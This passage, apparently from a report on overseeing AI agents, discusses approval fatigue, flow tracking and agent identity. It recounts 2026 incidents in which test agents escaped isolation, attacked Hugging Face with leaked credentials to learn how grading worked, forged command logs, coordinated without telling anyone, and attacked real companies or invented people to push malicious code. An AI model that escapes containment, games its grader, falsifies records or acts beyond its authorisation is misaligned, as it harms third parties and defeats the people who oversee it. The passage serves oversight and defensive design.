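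| Path for other people's data | Any use of untrusted data in a consequential action | The harness can block one action and let the rest continue |
| Principal | The delegation, and any extension of it | Alice can revoke it, and the bank can suspend the agent |
| Component | Proposals that the policy sends to a person | The company that runs the harness can halt it or change the policy |

Withdrawing an agent's authority and ending its task are separate steps, and Alice may not be able to do both. She can revoke the delegation at her bank, but if the assistant runs on the company's servers, only the company can be sure of ending the task.

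### Approval fatigue

Asking the user before each risky step can prevent mistakes and produce a record of consent, but only if the user reads the requests. NIST warns that people who get too many requests start approving them without reading them.

A simple calculation shows how extra requests can make Alice less safe. Suppose she catches a false invoice whenever she reads the request, and reads a share r of the requests she gets. The chance that a false invoice gets through is then:

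1 − r

If the person approving an assistant's requests gets two a month and reads 90% of them, the chance that she approves a given request unread is 10%. If the assistant also asks before opening each email, and she then reads only 20% of the requests, the chance rises to 80%. These numbers are illustrative. NIST gives no measured rate of unread approvals, and Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the person would recognize an attack. The warning that frequent requests weaken oversight is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

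NIST mentions "flight plans" as one way to reduce the number of requests. The user approves a set of actions in advance instead of each step. A plan that Alice approves before the assistant opens her mail can't include the account numbers, so she would just be approving "pay the invoices" again. She needs to see the plan after the assistant has read the emails and before it pays anyone, with changed accounts marked.

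OpenAI's guide offers a way to decide where approvals belong by defining an agent's "maximum completed effect" as the most consequential outcome it can produce before it needs another independent decision. Alice's assistant can make any number of 500-euro payments to anyone, so its maximum completed effect could be her whole balance. If she had to approve every new payee, the assistant could still overpay suppliers or pay them twice, but only suppliers she knows. She would see perhaps a few requests a year and have a good reason to read each one. Approval also has to come early enough. OpenAI points out that approving an outgoing message doesn't undo the agent's reading of the confidential records behind it.

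### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity exercises with tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep off the internet and apart from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared internal service. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for the safety organization Redwood Research.)

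Many of the agents were working on exercises that had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the exercises discussed on the agents' message board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents had found a way to produce the right answers anyway, but they expected the grading software to check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. OpenAI's version of the software did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

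Giving the agents their own identities would not have prevented the attack. They used credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, which made those users appear responsible. An agent with its own credentials does not have to use them when it breaks in. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that it had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until July 20.

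Identities could have helped more inside OpenAI, where the shared service let agents leave messages without authenticating. If the service had required credentials, OpenAI could have identified the runs using it to communicate and blocked their access.

Outside enforcement was already in place, since OpenAI ran the agents on isolated virtual computers, but the agents got out by combining several previously unknown software flaws.

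A second layer of oversight might have caught the agents. OpenAI has monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, but was not running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It already knew what to look for when it made this estimate, so the monitors might do worse on an unfamiliar attack. In later tests, OpenAI found that the harness and standing instructions from ChatGPT could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

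An alert is useful only if someone acts on it. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI has since clarified who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

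Flow tracking might have slowed the attack's spread. Messages from unknown agents are untrusted input, so an agent would have lost permission to take consequential actions after reading them. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO." Under a label policy, that message could not have authorized anything. But the agents that started the message board were trying to cheat before any other agent had written to them, so their plans would have been labeled trusted. Agents that can run their own code may also be able to avoid a harness that checks labels only on tool calls.

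#### When agents alter the record

The trace of Alice's payment is good evidence only if the model can't write it. Some of OpenAI's agents found a way to make the record of a command differ from the command they ran. Wijk and colleagues found such false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The entries they noticed were small, obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out subtler changes. The agents were trying to deceive the grading software, with little sign that they were trying to deceive people, but a false entry misleads an investigator in either case.

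Even accurate records were hard to use, because the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and only six days at OpenAI's offices. They relied on AI agents to read most of the material, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and they made mistakes and sometimes described malicious behavior too charitably. The investigation covered only July 7 to 13 in any depth, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

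None of the agents told a person what was happening. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases where an agent considered it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. A designer could give agents an easy way to report a problem, though these agents might not have used it.

### Attribution among hundreds of agents

The agents on the message board chose their own names. On July 13, one of them posted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then started signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, at least 19 had published keys, and they had sent 429 signed messages.

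The signatures showed that a message came from whichever agent had first claimed the name, but not that the signer had any right to give orders. In the terms of the 1992 theory of authentication, the agents could establish "Agent says go," but nobody at OpenAI had stated that "Agent controls go." At least one agent considered verifying a signed message, then ran the script without checking the signature.

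Agents followed one another's instructions and accepted one another's refusals, even though no legitimate authority backed this system of approvals. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen runs had received work that traced back to it. When one agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent complied.

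Investigators could attribute the attack at several levels:

| Unit | What it helps explain | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A single run | Which agent took a particular step | How many small steps added up to an attack |
| The model | Why so many runs behaved alike | Why some runs of the same model refused to join |
| The group on the message board | How the plan grew and spread | Who outside the group could have stopped it |
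| OpenAI | Who set up the tests and controlled them | Which run or safeguard failed |

Ending a single run is not enough to stop an attack like this. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newer agent, which had the same exercise and a larger budget. The newer agent then coordinated much of the work on deceiving the grading software, and the attack grew out of that work. Ending the first agent's run after it had passed on its notes would have changed little.

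Removing the agents' means of communication did not work for long either. When OpenAI rebuilt the shared service in early July, it wiped an earlier message board as a side effect, and by July 8 agents had made another. Stopping many runs at once may be more effective. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all eleven of the attack's most important coordinators, stopped together for reasons the investigators could not determine. Activity then fell sharply, though this may also have been because the agents had failed to find what they wanted at Hugging Face.

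An overseer therefore must be able to find and stop every run that shares a means of communication. That may become harder. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* warns that misaligned coordination may not be obvious from any single transcript, and imagines an employee who handles alerts from hundreds of agents and sees only summaries written by other models. The problem was less severe in July because many individual agents wrote openly about the group and its plans.

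Deciding who is answerable doesn't require choosing among the agents. OpenAI can explain itself to Hugging Face and pay for repairs, which a run or a message board can't do, and it is also the party that California sued.

### Claude models on the real internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The incidents involved seven runs, in which the models worked alone. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected.

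In the incident that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name was similar to the fictional target's. An internal research model broke into other parties' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real.

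Anthropic believes that effective isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The component model also implies isolation, since a check on outgoing connections doesn't depend on what the agent believes about its surroundings. A separate identity would have made the intrusions easier for the victims to trace, but it wouldn't have stopped Mythos 5 from registering an account with a disposable email address.

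Flow tracking would have helped little, because the false claim that the models were offline came from a trusted source, the people who set up the exercise.

The instructions also didn't specify which systems the models could attack. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. That supports giving agents a clearly limited task. Mythos 5 was less responsive. When it saw stronger hints that its environment was real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

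#### Monitors that listen to the agent

Anthropic also tested whether its current safeguards would have caught the behavior. Its live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught it reliably. A different monitor, which reviews the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated as true the model's repeated claim that it was in a simulation. A bank would make the same mistake if it judged Alice's payment by the assistant's explanation of why account X was correct.

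Anthropic had made a similar error in July, when it reported that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward that belief, and it regretted relying so heavily on what they had written. A log can record an agent's stated reason exactly without showing that the agent acted for that reason.

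The records of these incidents existed long before anyone understood them. Anthropic found one incident from January 2026 only in August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic was judging its own models, mostly with its own tools, but it has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

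### The UK's 122 test runs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem without any failure of isolation. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Claude Mythos 5, which AISI used in 43 of the runs, took 17 of the actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

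AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an "authority failure," because the agents could do more than anyone meant to authorize. He contrasts it with the "containment failure" at OpenAI, where agents defeated the controls. Bhushan, who designs identity systems for companies, would require proof that each action traces back to an original delegation. That would help inside one organization, but in AISI's case the people the agent contacted had no reason to ask for such proof, so the check would have had to happen where traffic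 left AISI's own systems.

A check there could have prevented much of the harm. The agents needed to download files, so a narrower rule might have allowed downloads from approved sites and blocked new accounts, posts and messages. AISI is now building such controls, along with monitoring that can block an action during a test. It says it had judged open access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

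Giving each agent an identity would not have stopped an agent from inventing more identities. To prevent that, websites would have to require users to show who is behind each account, and many don't. Identity also became less reliable over time, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. A website's log might therefore show several agents as one user. Flow tracking could have limited the later agents, since the instructions they found were untrusted text, but it would not have limited the agent that wrote them.

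The unsanctioned behavior took place between July 25 and 28, and AISI did not detect it until the morning of July 28. Its general security monitoring then flagged traffic through a network that hides the traffic's origin, and staff ended every run within an hour. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, the monitoring might have missed it.

The maintainer's refusal is evidence that human approval can work. The maintainer was reviewing one proposed change to a familiar project, which is much easier than answering dozens of requests from an assistant. But this is one case, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several instances.

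### Treating agents as insiders

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed that companies treat advanced AI models like powerful insiders who may make mistakes or be compromised. He also wants an authorized person to be able to stop a model mid-task, The Next Web reported.

The proposal combines the principal and component models. It treats the agent as an insider who, like a principal, has a name, an account, limited permissions and a record of their actions. It also assumes, as the component model does, that the insider may be mistaken or compromised, so the company shouldn't rely on the agent's good behavior to keep a mistake from becoming a disaster. This suits the incidents at Anthropic and AISI, where the agents mostly caused trouble through access that someone had given them, deliberately or not.

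Companies already guard against insiders by separating duties, reviewing unusual activity and removing access when someone changes jobs. For Alice, the equivalent is the old bookkeeping rule that whoever enters a supplier's new bank details may not also approve them.

An employee has habits that the agent may lack. OpenAI's guide compares its invoice agent, which tries to renew a lapsing subscription, with an employee and a conventional program in the same situation. The employee recognizes that renewing is a new commitment and asks a manager. The conventional program stops because its rules don't cover the case. The agent can use discretion like the employee and act as fast as the program, but it may not reliably stop where either of them would.

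Sanctions also work differently on AI agents than on employees. An employee who might steal from the company has a job, savings and freedom to lose. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents took risks that would probably end their own runs or make them fail their exercises, because the results might help other agents. Threatening to shut down such an agent would be a weak deterrent, although shutting it down would still stop it.

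Separation of duties depends on insiders not readily conspiring. Human conspirators have to find one another, build trust and risk being reported. Of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the Hugging Face attack took off, over 90% soon joined in, and none alerted a person. A few refused, so copies of a model don't always act alike. But a company that has one copy check another's work can't count on the independence it expects from two employees.

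In other ways, agents are easier to oversee than employees. A company can pause an agent at any moment without an employment dispute. It can also read the agent's reasoning and rerun a day's work twenty times, or with one email changed, which it can't do with a bookkeeper. Anthropic did something similar when it reran parts of its incidents with the evidence changed. Alice's provider could test the assistant this way before giving it access to her account, by sending it hundreds of invoices with changed bank details and counting how many it pays.
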